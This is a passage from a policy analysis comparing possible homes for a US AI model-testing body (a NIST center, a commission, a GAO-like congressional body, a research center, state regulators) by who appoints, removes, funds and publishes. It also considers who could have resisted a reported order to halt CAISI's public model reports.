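| Center in NIST | Commerce Department leaders | The same leaders, at the president's request if he makes one | Congress, through the department's budget | None in statute |
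| Multi-member commission | President, with Senate consent | President, if the commission has executive power | Congress, or fees if the law allows | Congress could write one |
| Body under Congress, like the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | President, from names that congressional leaders recommend, with Senate consent | Congress only | Congress | Reports to Congress, which are mostly public |
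| Federally funded research center | The contractor that runs it | The contractor, though the sponsoring agency can end the agreement | The sponsoring agency | Set by the contract, usually with agency review |
| State regulator | Usually the governor | Governor or legislature, depending on the state | State budget or fees | Set by state law |

The president has some influence over every federal body in the table, but much more over some than others. The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, serves a single 15-year term and so stays in office after the president who made the appointment has left. Congress can remove the comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes such as neglect of duty.

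The GAO's independence from the president limits what it can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not let the comptroller general, the GAO's head, decide on binding spending cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An AI testing body modeled on the GAO could test models and tell the public that one was dangerous, but it could not stop the release.

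Congress could work within this limit by having a body under Congress run the tests and publish the results, while the commerce secretary or another executive official decided what to do about them. An official who wanted to allow the release of a dangerous model would then have to overrule a public finding.

### Who could have refused to stop publishing

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Nobody at CAISI could have refused for long, because the commerce secretary could have replaced its head the same day. Career staff have more protection, since an agency needs a reason to fire them and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But Trump also dismissed a Democratic member of that board, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after *Slaughter*, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*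 reports. A scientist fired for publishing a test would therefore have to appeal to board members the president can remove.

A legal duty to publish would help even if officials could still be fired. It would make an order to stop publishing unlawful, and a court could enforce it by ordering the agency to release a document, which is much simpler than reinstating a fired official. The court case could still take months, and the model might be on sale by then.

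The members of a commission could have voted to refuse. Trump could then have dismissed them, but he would have had to do it openly, and the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements. However, if the law required a quorum to approve each report, firing them would stop publication as effectively as the order. Congress could prevent this by requiring staff to release each report a fixed number of days after a test unless the commissioners voted to withhold it. Reports would then still come out if the commission had no members.

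A research center's director would not work for the president, but the center would need its sponsor's permission to publish. Under the plan to have Defense Department centers assess models, the sponsor would be the department itself, which includes the NSA. If the department refused permission, the director could protest or resign, but the report would stay private.

The GAO could have refused. In May 2025 it turned away staff from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, saying that the GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and it later published findings that the administration had illegally withheld money. An administration could retaliate by denying it classified information, and developers could decline to show it their models. Congress could also punish it. House Republicans proposed cutting its budget nearly in half for 2026, although Congress kept its funding flat. In 1995 Congress defunded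 and closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than two decades.

Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, has so far kept her job after publishing something about AI that the White House may not have liked. On May 9, 2025, she issued a draft report questioning the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, and the White House told her the next day that she was fired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*. She says the report was the reason. An appeals court ordered in September 2025 that she stay in office while she sued, and Robertson (2026), in *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, reports that she was still there a year later. The administration has since asked the court again to let it remove her.

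Her case depends on whether her office belongs to Congress or the president. The government argues that she "wields executive power" because she regulates copyrights, according to PBS's *Trump administration asks the Supreme Court to allow it to fire head*. An AI tester in the legislative branch could avoid that argument if it regulated nothing. It would be safer, for instance, if it didn't certify private auditors, a job the FRONTIER Act would give to CAISI.

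A state regulator could also have ignored the order, since the president cannot dismiss state officials. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York has created an office to assess those developers and publish yearly reports. Neither state runs its own tests of hacking ability, and their officials mostly lack the clearances to learn what foreign hackers can do. The federal government can also weaken these regulators. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would override many of them.
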